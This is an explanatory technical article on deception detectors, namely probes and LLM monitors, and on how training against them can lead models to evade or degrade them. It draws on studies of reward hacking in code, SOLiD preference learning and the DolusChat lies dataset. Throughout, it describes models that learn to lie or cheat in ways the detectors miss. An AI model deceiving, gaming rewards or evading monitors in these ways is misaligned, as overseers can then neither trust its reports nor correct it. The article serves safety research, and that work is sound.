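# Making deception detectors robust to optimization pressure

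## Deception detectors and what optimization does to them

A deception detector is a classifier that flags when a language model is lying or cheating. It scores the model's output, or the internal state behind that output, and a high score means the answer is probably deceptive. Developers can use a detector to audit a finished model, to monitor a deployed one, or to train a model by lowering the reward for answers the detector flags. Training this way could make the model honest, but the model could also learn to avoid the penalty by deceiving in ways the detector misses.

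### What a detector has to find

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI, 2025) defines lie detection as classifying whether a statement is a lie "for the model in question". The same false statement can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another, so whoever labels the data must first establish what the model takes to be true.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) shows one way of doing this, with transcripts from the Liars' Bench dataset. A user asks whether a statement is true or false. The system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, instructs the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judges correctly.

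Lies that a model is instructed to tell are easy to collect, but they are only one kind of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes others from the same dataset. One model has learned a user's gender and denies knowing it, because it has instructions to keep it secret. Another answers multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity in a harmful context and picks options that contradict the beliefs it showed earlier. A detector that has learned to recognise obedience to the instruction "lie" may be of little use in either case.

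Detectors also look for cheating, or reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is computed instead of doing the task. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B, programming problems with a reward for passing tests, and left a loophole that let programs bypass the tests. Experiments on training against detectors often use coding tasks of this kind because the experimenter can check independently whether the model cheated. However, results about cheating on code may not carry over to lies about what a model knows.

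### Probes

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a detector that takes these activations as input. It is usually a linear classifier on a single layer.

To train a probe, a researcher collects answers labeled honest or deceptive, runs the model over them and records the activations at the chosen layer, often averaging over the tokens of the reply. This gives a vector h for each answer. The researcher then fits a vector of weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for deceptive answers and low for honest ones. A logistic function can convert the score to a value between 0 and 1. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far along that direction an answer lies. Running the probe adds almost no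 computation, since the model computes its activations anyway.

The case for probes is that a model probably needs an internal representation of the truth it is concealing in order to deceive only when it will not be caught, or to keep a false story consistent across many situations. If so, a probe could extract that information even when the text contains no trace of it. FAR.AI concedes that a model could learn to answer "No" by reflex, without such a representation, when someone asks whether it is misaligned.

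A linear probe can recover only what the model represents linearly, and it can learn the wrong feature. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) points out that when the honest and deceptive halves of a training set differ only in the system prompt, the probe can learn style instead of deception if the prompts also induce a difference in style. Testing the probe on types of lies that weren't in its training data gives some protection against this error.

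### LLM monitors

An LLM monitor is a detector that is itself a language model. It reads the output of the policy (the model in training), the policy's chain of thought (the working that many models write out before they answer), or both, as in OpenAI's 2025 experiment with a chain-of-thought monitor. The experimenter gives the monitor a description of the task and the misbehaviour to look for, adds the text, and asks for a suspicion score, commonly from 0 to 10. Wong and colleagues described reward hacking to their monitor in general terms, without mentioning the particular loophole. Their monitor returned only whole numbers, so they could not tune its sensitivity as finely as a probe's.

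AI companies, third-party organisations and governments already use such monitors during training, evaluation and deployment, according to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). Even simple prompted monitors could distinguish reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) from ordinary work fairly well in METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), which contains 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research problems.

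An LLM monitor has broad knowledge of the world, which a probe fitted from scratch lacks, but it depends on text. According to FAR.AI, this means that someone has to supply a monitor capable and trustworthy enough to supervise the policy, and that the monitor cannot access knowledge the policy has but never expresses.

### Measuring detection

A detector gives each answer a score and flags every answer that scores above a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of deceptive answers that it flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest answers that it flags.

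Suppose four deceptive answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five honest ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags three of the four deceptive answers and one of the five honest ones, so the TPR is 75% and the FPR is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches the fourth deceptive answer but raises the FPR to 40%. Raising it to 0.75 reduces the FPR to zero and the TPR to 50%.

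AUROC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR at every threshold, so it doesn't depend on the choice of a single threshold. It equals the probability that a random deceptive answer scores above a random honest one. In the example, the deceptive answer scores higher in 17 of the 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. The best of METR's prompted monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

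Work on probes usually starts from the experiments in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tried two training sets, one with contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and one with responses to simple role-play scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, where Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed in safety evaluations. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set for a 1% FPR on ordinary chat unrelated to deception, their probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

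They nonetheless concluded that current performance was "insufficient as a robust defence against deception". One difficulty is that when deception is rare, most flagged answers are honest. If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, then 100,000 answers contain 100 deceptive ones, of which a probe with a 95% TPR catches 95. With a 1% FPR, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in eleven is correct. A human reviewer might tolerate that, but a training process that penalises every flagged answer would mostly penalise honest ones. These rates were also measured on a model that had never trained against the probe, so they don't show how well the probe would work on one that had.

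### Evasion and degradation

Training can spoil a detector in two different ways, and the remedies differ. Evasion means that deceptive answers come to score below the threshold the detector had before training. Degradation means that the detector loses its ability to tell deceptive answers from honest ones at any threshold. Aether Research, in *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, draws this distinction and measures degradation with d′ ("d-prime"), a statistic from signal detection theory. It is the distance between the mean scores on deceptive and honest answers, in standard deviations:

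d′ = (mean score on deceptive answers − mean score on honest answers) / standard deviation

If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ, d′ fixes the AUROC. Take one random deceptive answer and one random honest answer and subtract the second score from the first. The difference also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is d′σ and, because the variances of independent quantities add, its standard deviation is √2·σ. AUROC is the probability that this difference exceeds zero, so

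AUROC = Φ(d′σ / √2σ) = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* gives the general formula for unequal variances, which reduces to this one when they are equal.

In one of Aether's runs, the d′ of a strong LLM monitor fell from 3.75 to 1.25. Converting d′ to AUROC with Φ(d′/√2) gives a drop from 0.996 to about 0.81. Under the same assumptions, the TPR at a 1% FPR is Φ(d′ − 2.33), which falls from about 92% to about 14%. Small drops near the top of the AUROC scale can therefore mean large losses in TPR at the strict thresholds people would want to use.

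A hypothetical example shows how the two failures differ. Suppose a probe gives honest answers a mean score of 3 and deceptive ones a mean of 7, each with a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is 4. A threshold of 5.33 yields a 1% FPR and a TPR of about 95%. If training lowers every score by 3, deceptive answers average 4, and the old threshold catches only about 9% of them. This is evasion without degradation, because d′ is still 4 and lowering the threshold to 2.33 restores the original performance. Suppose instead that the deceptive mean stays at 7 while the honest mean rises to 6. The old threshold still catches 95% of the deceptive answers, but it also flags about three quarters of the honest ones, and because d′ has dropped to 1, no other threshold can restore the original performance. The monitor in Aether's run failed in this second way, as its scores on cheating stayed high while its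 scores on honest code rose.

Recalibration requires new answers with trustworthy labels, so even the milder failure is harmless only if someone has an independent way to tell which answers are deceptive.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control. The popular version is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

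A deception detector relies on the regularity that low scores go with honest answers. The researcher established that link on the model's answers from before training. Training changes the answers, and if the score affects the reward, the score also influences how they change. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of monitors for reward hacking in code, calls this a feedback loop, in which optimization alters the behaviour that the monitor has to detect. The same problem is familiar from training on human preferences, where developers fit a reward model to people's judgements and then train the policy to score well on it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

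The law describes a tendency. How fast the link breaks down, and whether it must break down at all, depends partly on how training uses the detector's score.

### Indirect pressure: the policy gradient

In reinforcement learning the policy samples answers, each answer receives a reward, and an update to the weights makes well-rewarded answers more likely. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy, with weights θ, gives answer y to some prompt. Let R(y) be the reward for the task, D(y) the detector's score and λ the size of the penalty. Training aims to maximise the expected net reward,

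J = Σ π(y) [R(y) − λD(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose that D depends only on the text of the answer, as it does for an LLM monitor. Then the weights θ enter only through π, and the gradient of J with respect to θ is

∇J = Σ [R(y) − λD(y)] ∇π(y).

Nobody can sum over every possible answer. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log π = ∇π/π, so ∇π(y) can be replaced by π(y)∇log π(y), and the sum becomes an average over answers that the policy itself samples:

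∇J = E[(R − λD) ∇log π].

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) calls this the score function estimator, also known as REINFORCE. ("Score" here is a statistical term unrelated to the detector's score.) The vector ∇log π(y) points in the direction that makes answer y more likely. The number R − λD sets how far to move along that direction, and whether forwards or backwards. The detector affects the update only through this number. As *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) explains, the quantity being optimized in such an estimator need not be differentiable or even continuous. It can be a yes-or-no flag or a whole number written by an LLM monitor. The drawback is that the estimate is noisy, because it uses only the value of that quantity and ignores its slope.

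This pressure is indirect because the update reweights answers the policy has already produced and carries no information about which change to an answer would have lowered the score.

### Direct pressure: backpropagating through a probe

A probe on the policy's own activations allows something stronger. Its score depends on the text and also on the weights that turn the text into activations, so it should be written D(y, θ), and the full gradient acquires a second term:

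∇J = E[(R − λD) ∇log π] − λE[∇D],

where ∇D is the derivative of the score with respect to θ while the text stays fixed. Ordinary reinforcement learning leaves this term out and treats the probe's score as a number from outside. Backpropagating through the probe puts it in. For a linear probe the derivative of the raw score w·h + b with respect to the activations is simply w, and backpropagation carries it down to every weight that influences the probed layer. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) describes such pathwise methods in general as pushing the parameters into the cost function and then differentiating it.

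Direct pressure is considerably stronger than indirect pressure. For each answer, it supplies the change in the weights that lowers the probe's score fastest, and that change can leave the answer as deceptive as before. Indirect pressure works only when the policy happens to sample an answer with a lower score. Both can still cause representation drift, a change in how the model encodes a concept. Indirect pressure can do so without a gradient through the probe because the same weights produce the answers and the activations, so an update that makes some answers more likely also alters the activations.

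### Why indirect pressure can still favour missed deception

A toy calculation with λ = 1 shows the mechanism. The policy samples four answers to one problem. Training algorithms commonly subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward to reduce noise. The last column shows the weight each answer then receives.

| Sampled answer | R | D | R − D | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
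| Honest and wrong | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.525 |
| Honest and right | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.475 |
| Cheats, high detector score | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.325 |
| Cheats, low detector score | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.375 |

The update reinforces the honest solution, but it reinforces the cheat with the low score nearly as much. If the problem is too hard for the policy to solve honestly, the second row, which is the honest solution, disappears. The remaining weights are then about −0.37, −0.17 and +0.53, so the update reinforces only the missed cheat. The model doesn't need to know that a detector exists for this to happen. Selection among its own answers is enough if it sometimes samples deception that the detector misses.

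A high TPR before training therefore offers less protection than it seems to. If a detector catches 95% of deceptive answers and training removes exactly those, only the missed 5% remain. The detector's TPR on them is zero, even though neither the detector nor the remaining answers have changed.

How much this matters depends on whether the detector's errors follow a pattern. Wong and colleagues tested this by building artificial detectors from the true labels and flipping a random share of them, so that the errors had no pattern to learn. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these detectors did as well as or better than a real probe and a real LLM monitor of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing reward hacking and at preserving the model's skill. The reward values may explain this. In the coding tasks, a successful cheat earned 3.5 points, and a 3-point penalty on nine cheats out of ten reduces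 its expected value to 0.8. An honest attempt was worth about 1.25, allowing for failures and false alarms, so cheating has the higher expected reward only if the detector catches fewer than 75% of cheats. When errors are random, every style of cheating is caught at the same rate, and the policy can't lower that rate by changing how it cheats. A real detector catches some styles less often than others, and a policy that shifts toward those styles faces a much lower catch rate than the average measured before training.

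FAR.AI argues that the weaknesses of probes should be harder for ordinary reinforcement learning to exploit than those of LLM monitors. Its reasons are that new internal representations are hard to learn late in training, suppressing old ones tends to damage the model's abilities, and typical training puts less pressure on internal features than on outputs. The last point has some support, because the policy gradient has no term that acts directly on the activations. But evasion is still possible even if it is harder. In studies by Wong and colleagues, Aether Research and others, models learned during training to evade activation detectors, sometimes including detectors that were not used in the training.

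A developer who watches only the monitor's score cannot tell success from failure. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained policies on code against monitors that had all passed the same accuracy test beforehand. Within one configuration, runs that differed only in their random seed all finished with a median score of zero, but the share of reward hacking in their behaviour ranged from low to almost total. Zhou and Tao conclude that a separate check on behaviour is necessary.

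## Using the detector only to label data, and limiting how far the model moves

A developer can reduce the pressure on a detector by using it only to label the training data. The detector then never scores the answers that the policy writes during reinforcement learning, and no gradient passes through it. Most training pipelines also restrain the policy with a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model. Most of the evidence on combining the two comes from researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested a labelling procedure called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors). *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) then tested it on models up to fifty times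 as large.

### How SOLiD works

SOLiD is a form of preference learning, in which labellers choose between pairs of answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they choose. A plausible lie can fool a labeller who doesn't check the facts. Labellers who do check are too expensive to review every answer, so SOLiD uses a probe to decide which ones they review.

1. Expensive labellers mark a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive. The developer trains a probe on the model's activations for these answers.
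2. The probe scores every answer in a much larger set. Flagged answers go to an expensive labeller, who prefers the truth. The rest go to a cheap labeller, who prefers a lie as long as nobody has exposed it.
3. The labellers' verdicts turn each pair into a chosen and a rejected answer. The developer fine-tunes the model on the chosen answers, and the result is the reference model.
4. A reward model learns from the pairs to give chosen answers higher scores than rejected ones.
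5. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model. Reinforcement learning then trains it to write answers that the reward model scores highly, while the KL penalty holds it back.

The probe is used only in the first two steps, but it still influences the policy. The reward model learns to predict labels that depend partly on the probe, so it becomes a rough imitation of the probe that takes text as input, and the policy trains against that imitation. This puts indirect optimization pressure on the probe, but the pressure is weaker because the reward model learned from a limited number of noisy labels.

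Cundy and Gleave expect developers to adopt something like SOLiD because it saves money. Simply giving labellers an alarm for suspicious answers amounts to the same procedure. Suppose that one in ten of 120,000 answers is a lie, and that 3,000 expensive labels are enough to train a probe with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%. The probe flags 9,600 lies and 5,400 honest answers, and labelling these too brings the total to 18,000 expensive labels. Checking 18,000 answers at random would expose only 15% of the lies.

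### The DolusChat dataset

Both studies use DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 examples that Cundy and Gleave generated with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each example has a system prompt containing several facts, a question related to at least one of them, and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. An answer counts as deceptive here if the context directly contradicts it. In one example, the assistant is an entertainment app that, according to its log, recommended age-inappropriate content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it and mentions a 12% rise in usage.

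Cundy and Gleave set aside 5% of the examples for the probe and another 5% for the final evaluation, leaving 58,500 pairs for preference learning. A fixed rule stood in for both kinds of labeller. The probe, a logistic regression on the middle layer, had an AUROC of 0.993 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The true positive rate (TPR) was varied by moving the threshold of this one probe. Catching more lies therefore meant flagging more honest answers too, and the cost of sending these false positives to the expensive labeller set the practical limit on the TPR. Catching more than 99% of the lies in DolusChat meant flagging over 10% of the honest answers.

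### What the rewards encourage

The labelling rule assigns 2 points to an undetected lie, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a lie that the probe catches. A policy that lies indiscriminately earns on average

2 × (1 − TPR) − 1 × TPR = 2 − 3·TPR.

Telling the truth scores 1 point, so indiscriminate lying scores higher than honesty only if the TPR is below one third. At a TPR of 80%, indiscriminate lying scores −0.4 points on average. But a policy that learns which lies the probe misses scores 2 points each time, whatever the TPR.

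The reward model has to infer these values from choices between answers. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, converts them into the probability that a labeller chooses the lie:

P(lie chosen) = exp(R_lie) / [exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth)].

The probability that a labeller prefers the lie is e²/(e² + e), or 73%, if the lie is undetected, and e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e), or 12%, if it is caught. Cundy and Gleave give 5% for the caught lie, which is the result for a gap of 3 points instead of 2. FAR.AI's 2025 summary of the work, *Avoiding AI Deception*, states that labellers prefer the truth to a caught lie 88% of the time, which agrees with the formula.

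Over the whole dataset, labellers choose the lie in a fraction 0.73 − 0.61·TPR of pairs. At a TPR of 70% that is 30% of pairs, so a policy that only reproduced this overall preference would lie in about 30% of its answers. A reward model that could not distinguish caught lies from undetected ones would score the truth higher at any TPR above 38%. If a policy still lies most of the time when the TPR is above 38%, training has probably picked up something about which lies the probe misses.

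### How often the trained policies lied

Cundy and Gleave compared two training algorithms. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question, eight in this study, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. DPO (direct preference optimization) adjusts the model so that the chosen answer in each existing pair becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. It uses no reward model or new samples.

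With GRPO, policies lied in more than 85% of their answers when the TPR was below roughly 70 to 75%. The rate fell sharply above that range, and a policy trained with a TPR of 95% lied in 8% of its answers. With DPO, the rate stayed under 25% at realistic TPRs and rose gradually as the TPR fell, roughly in line with the share of pairs in which labellers chose the lie. The original Llama model lied in 22% of its answers, so the DPO policies that lied most at those TPRs were about as honest as the model they came from.

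The GRPO policies that lied had learned to evade the detector, but it was still somewhat useful. In a run with a TPR of 57%, 93% of the answers were lies, and almost all of these lies scored below the training threshold. Many still scored well above honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also produced more false positives.

These rates are probably too low. In both studies GPT-4o judged whether an answer was deceptive, but Hollinsworth and colleagues gave it stricter instructions that also covered misleading omissions. They applied both sets of instructions to 200 answers from an 8B policy of their own, trained at a TPR of 70%. The stricter instructions raised the share judged deceptive from 57.5% to 74%. A human who labelled the 33 disputed answers without seeing either verdict agreed with the stricter verdict on 28.

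### Why exploration matters

GRPO rewards each of the eight answers to a question separately, so if the policy tells several different lies in response to the same question, it can learn directly which ones the reward model scores highly. DPO has only one lie per question to learn from. To learn what undetected lies have in common, it would have to compare answers to different questions, which also differ in many other ways. It can still learn how often labellers prefer lies overall, which may be why its deception rate rises so smoothly.

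The reward model also needs examples of undetected lies. The preference data contain 58,500 lies, of which 17,550 go undetected at a TPR of 70%, 5,850 at 90% and 585 at 99%. With only 585 examples, a reward model may never learn what distinguishes these lies.

To see what a more capable reward model would do, Cundy and Gleave trained one on the true reward values instead of the labellers' noisy choices. GRPO policies then became honest only above a TPR of about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. The 60% figure is lower than the 70 to 75% they give elsewhere, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but one would expect an increase from a reward model that learns more from the same data.

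Cundy and Gleave doubt that this is the whole explanation. When the TPR fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the stronger reward model recognised rose from about 35% to 55%, but the policy's deception rate jumped from about 25% to 90%. No known formula predicts at what TPR the jump will occur, so a TPR that proved safe in one training run may not be safe with a better reward model. They recommend a TPR above 90%, which leaves some margin above the jump they observed.

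### What the KL penalty can and cannot do

With a KL penalty, reinforcement learning maximises

Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, π_ref(y) is the same probability for the reference model, and β is the KL coefficient. The second sum is the KL divergence. To find the best policy, differentiate with respect to each π(y) and set all the derivatives equal to one constant, because the probabilities must add up to one. The result is

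π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β).

Training makes high-reward answers more common, but each answer starts at its frequency in the reference model, and a large β keeps it near that frequency.

Suppose the reference model tells the truth in 80% of its answers and lies in the other 20%, and the probe misses 30% of the lies, so 6% of all answers are undetected lies. An undetected lie earns one point more than the truth, so the odds of an undetected lie against the truth in the best policy are (0.06/0.80)·exp(1/β). With β at 0.5, the odds are 0.55, and about 36% of answers are undetected lies. With β at 0.1, exp(1/β) is about 22,000, and almost all answers are undetected lies.

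The experiments in *Avoiding AI Deception* show a similar sensitivity at intermediate TPRs. At a TPR of about 68%, raising β from 0 to 0.5 cut the deception rate of GRPO policies from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. At about 90%, changing β had much less effect, and for DPO it had no significant effect.

The KL penalty can't explain why policies were mostly honest at a TPR of 90%. In the example above, a probe with that TPR would reduce undetected lies to 2% of the reference model's answers. With β at 0.1, the default in these experiments, the optimal policy would still favour undetected lies by about 550 to 1. Cundy and Gleave attribute the honesty to the reward model's failure to learn from so few undetected lies. Training may also have stopped well short of the optimum. On either explanation, the rewards still favoured undetected lies but training failed to find them, so a more capable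 reward model or longer training could lead to a deceptive policy.

A stronger KL penalty would help, but it restricts what the model can learn from reinforcement learning. Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models are using lower and lower KL coefficients, and are unsure whether the values in their own experiments would be practical for frontier models.

### Larger models

Scale could help, because larger models have clearer internal representations for a probe to read, or hurt, because a larger reward model can learn more from a few undetected lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the effect of scale on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion. They trained the policies with CISPO, a variant of GRPO.

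A fixed β lets models of different sizes move by different amounts, which would confuse the comparison. The researchers therefore set a target KL divergence of 0.15 and adjusted β automatically during training to stay close to it. Their main measure was undetected deception, the share of all answers that were deceptive and scored below a fixed probe threshold of 0.999.

At a TPR of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% in the 1B Llama model to 14% in the 405B model. The decline was statistically robust at TPRs of 80% and above. At lower TPRs it depended on the 405B model, which the researchers had the resources to train only once per setting. Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend. The rates did not change when the researchers retrained the probe on the policies' own activations.

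Even at the best of these figures, one answer in seven was an undetected lie. The improvement with size also has an explanation unrelated to the probe. Before any of this training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers around 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%, partly because small models invent details not in the context.

To separate the influence of the reward model from that of the starting point, Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted a linear regression:

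U = a + b₁A + b₂U_ref + error.

Here U is the policy's rate of undetected deception, U_ref is the reference model's rate, and A is the reward model's AUROC for ranking undetected lies above honest answers. The researchers standardised both predictors to make b₁ and b₂ comparable, and ran the regression separately for fourteen groups of experiments. Both coefficients were positive in every group. The difference between them was statistically significant in only two groups, and in both the reward model had the larger influence.

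This fits the formula for the best policy, which depends on both the reference model's probabilities and the rewards. It also suggests why deception fell as model size increased. At TPRs of 80% and below, larger reward models were more likely to favour undetected lies, but larger reference models lied less, which offset the effect. The evidence is only tentative, because model size affects all three variables and some groups contained fewer than ten runs. If the explanation is right, deception will keep falling with size only if larger models are still more honest at the start, and a developer who suspects a model of deception can't assume that.

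The exact KL target seems to have mattered less. When the researchers repeated the Llama runs with a fixed β, the KL divergence varied widely between models, but the deception rates were close to those in the main experiment.

### Rejecting flagged answers without review

SOLiD still needs an expensive label for every flagged answer. A cheaper variant, SOLiD-Defer, gives flagged answers −1 point automatically, so it needs no expensive labels after the probe is trained. With 60,000 pairs, a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, this saves 48,600 expensive labels.

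The price is that false positives now affect the training signal. An honest answer earns 1 point if it passes and −1 if the probe flags it, so honesty earns 1 − 2·FPR on average. Indiscriminate lying still earns 2 − 3·TPR. Honesty is therefore the better choice between the two whenever

3·TPR − 2·FPR > 1.

In preliminary experiments by Cundy and Gleave, SOLiD-Defer produced mostly honest policies at TPRs of 80 to 90%, but deception rose again above 90%. They suggested that false positives, which become common above 90%, gave the reward model extra information about the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this rise. At TPRs of 90% and above, SOLiD-Defer and ordinary SOLiD both ended with roughly 10 to 20% undetected deception. The two remained close even with a poorly matched probe that flagged about half of all honest answers at a TPR of 99%.

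The inequality offers one possible reason. With those error rates, honesty earns 0 on average and indiscriminate lying earns −0.97, so even very noisy labels favour honesty. In their summary for FAR.AI, Hollinsworth and colleagues still warn that the two methods may perform differently when the FPR is high. Their test with the mismatched probe did not show this, but it covered only two model sizes.

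### When the probe meets unfamiliar answers

A developer who has no labelled lies from the task at hand may have to train the probe on other data. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried two substitutes for DolusChat. MASK contains 1,000 examples in which the system prompt pressures the model to deceive, and TrueFalseFacts contains 612 simple true or false statements. The table gives the share of honest DolusChat answers that each probe flagged when its TPR on DolusChat was 90%.

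| Probe trained on | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | not reported |

The policies trained with these substitute probes were about as honest as the others at high TPRs, but the labelling costs differed. Out of 60,000 honest answers, 180 would go to the expensive labeller at an FPR of 0.3%, compared with about 40,000 at an FPR of 67%. Without labelled examples from the new task, a developer also couldn't measure the TPR there, so they wouldn't know where to set the threshold.

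Changing the author of the answers can cause the same problem. At high TPRs, a probe trained on DolusChat's original text, which other companies' models had written, flagged more than half of the honest answers written by the 8B Llama model. Training the probe on the model's own answers largely solved this. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found a similar problem in language models fine-tuned to detect lies, which barely outperformed models that had only been prompted when the kinds of lie were unfamiliar.

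### How far the results carry over

Every comparison in these experiments pairs a truthful answer with a deceptive one, while real preference data mostly pair answers that differ in other ways. A labeller also normally compares the two answers directly, whereas SOLiD can send each answer in a pair to a different labeller. DolusChat doesn't measure how useful an answer is, so the experiments leave out the main reason to employ cheap labellers, which is that they can recognise a helpful answer even if they can't recognise a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not check whether their training damaged the models' other abilities.

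The lies in DolusChat contradict facts in the conversation, so an LLM monitor could catch them from the text alone. A probe would be more valuable for lies about something only the model knows, but neither study tested these. Neither study included reasoning models, whose long chains of thought could make deception harder for a probe to find or give an LLM monitor more to read. They also didn't cover training in which a program checks the answers, as in the coding tasks that Wong and colleagues used. That kind of training is partly replacing preference learning, and experiments on it usually include the detector's penalty directly in the reward.

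A more serious doubt is whether the probes can detect lies that the model wasn't told to tell. To build a dataset from the Llama models' own answers, Hollinsworth and colleagues often added an instruction to deceive, but the models sometimes deceived without one. The probes ranked an instructed lie above the truthful answer to the same question 90 to 100% of the time, but did so for uninstructed lies 53 to 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At the threshold used, the probe flagged 9% of the 8B model's uninstructed lies and 2% of the 70B model's.

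The researchers don't take this as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the uninstructed lies were few and subtle, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. But if cheap labellers preferred such lies as strongly as the simulated ones do, a TPR of 9% would make indiscriminate lying worth an average of 2 − 3 × 0.09 = 1.73 points, compared with 1 for telling the truth. The policy could then earn more by lying without learning anything about the probe.

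## Penalising flagged answers or discarding them

SOLiD keeps the detector out of reinforcement learning by using it only to label preference data. When a program checks the answers, as in coding, there are no preference labels, so the detector has to score the answers the policy writes during training. The developer can then either subtract a penalty from the reward of each flagged answer or drop flagged answers from the update, which is called screening. Both methods put indirect pressure on the detector, but they teach the policy different things.

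### One group of sixteen answers

GRPO weights each answer in the update by its advantage,

A = (reward of the answer − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the policy writes 16 programs for one problem. Three solve it, nine try honestly and fail, and four cheat by bypassing the tests. Every program that compiles earns 0.5 points, and a program that passes the tests, honestly or not, earns 3 more. The detector flags three of the four cheating programs and none of the honest ones.

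A 3-point penalty lowers each flagged cheat from 3.5 points to 0.5. Four answers then have 3.5 points and twelve have 0.5, so the mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 1.30. Screening instead gives the flagged cheats an advantage of zero and computes the mean and standard deviation from the other 13 answers. The table shows the resulting advantages.

| Answers | No detector | Penalty | Screening |
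|---|---|---|---|
| 3 honest solutions | +1.13 each | +1.73 each | +1.50 each |
| 9 honest failures | −0.88 each | −0.58 each | −0.67 each |
| 3 flagged cheats | +1.13 each | −0.58 each | 0 |
| 1 missed cheat | +1.13 | +1.73 | +1.50 |
| Sum over the four cheats | +4.54 | 0 | +1.50 |

With the penalty, the push away from the three flagged cheats exactly offsets the push towards the missed one, so whatever the four have in common, such as tampering with the tests, gets no net reinforcement. Screening discards the flagged cheats, so nothing offsets the missed one and the policy still learns to cheat from it.

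Screening does less damage than a penalty when the detector flags an honest answer. If the detector also flags one of the three correct solutions, the penalty gives that solution an advantage of −0.48, so the policy learns to avoid a correct program, whereas screening only discards it.

Neither method works well on a problem that the policy can't solve honestly. If all twelve honest answers fail, the advantages of the four cheats add up to +3.10 with the penalty and +3.46 with screening.

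### The December 2025 benchmark

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compared penalties and screening on Qwen3-4B, trained for 200 steps on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A loophole let the model's program overwrite the function that tested it. An answer counted as reward hacking if it passed the model's own version of the tests but failed the real ones.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. When trained without any intervention, it found the loophole in every run, usually after 80 to 100 steps. The trained models hacked in 79% of their answers to test problems, and another 14% of the answers were correct but still overwrote the tests.

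The researchers tried five detectors with each method:

- a perfect detector, which used the experimenters' own labels
- two simulated detectors with random errors, one 90% accurate and the other 70%
- a linear probe, trained on examples of hacking from held-out problems
- an LLM monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered only yes or no

They set the penalty equal to the 3-point reward for a correct solution and ran each combination three times with different random seeds.

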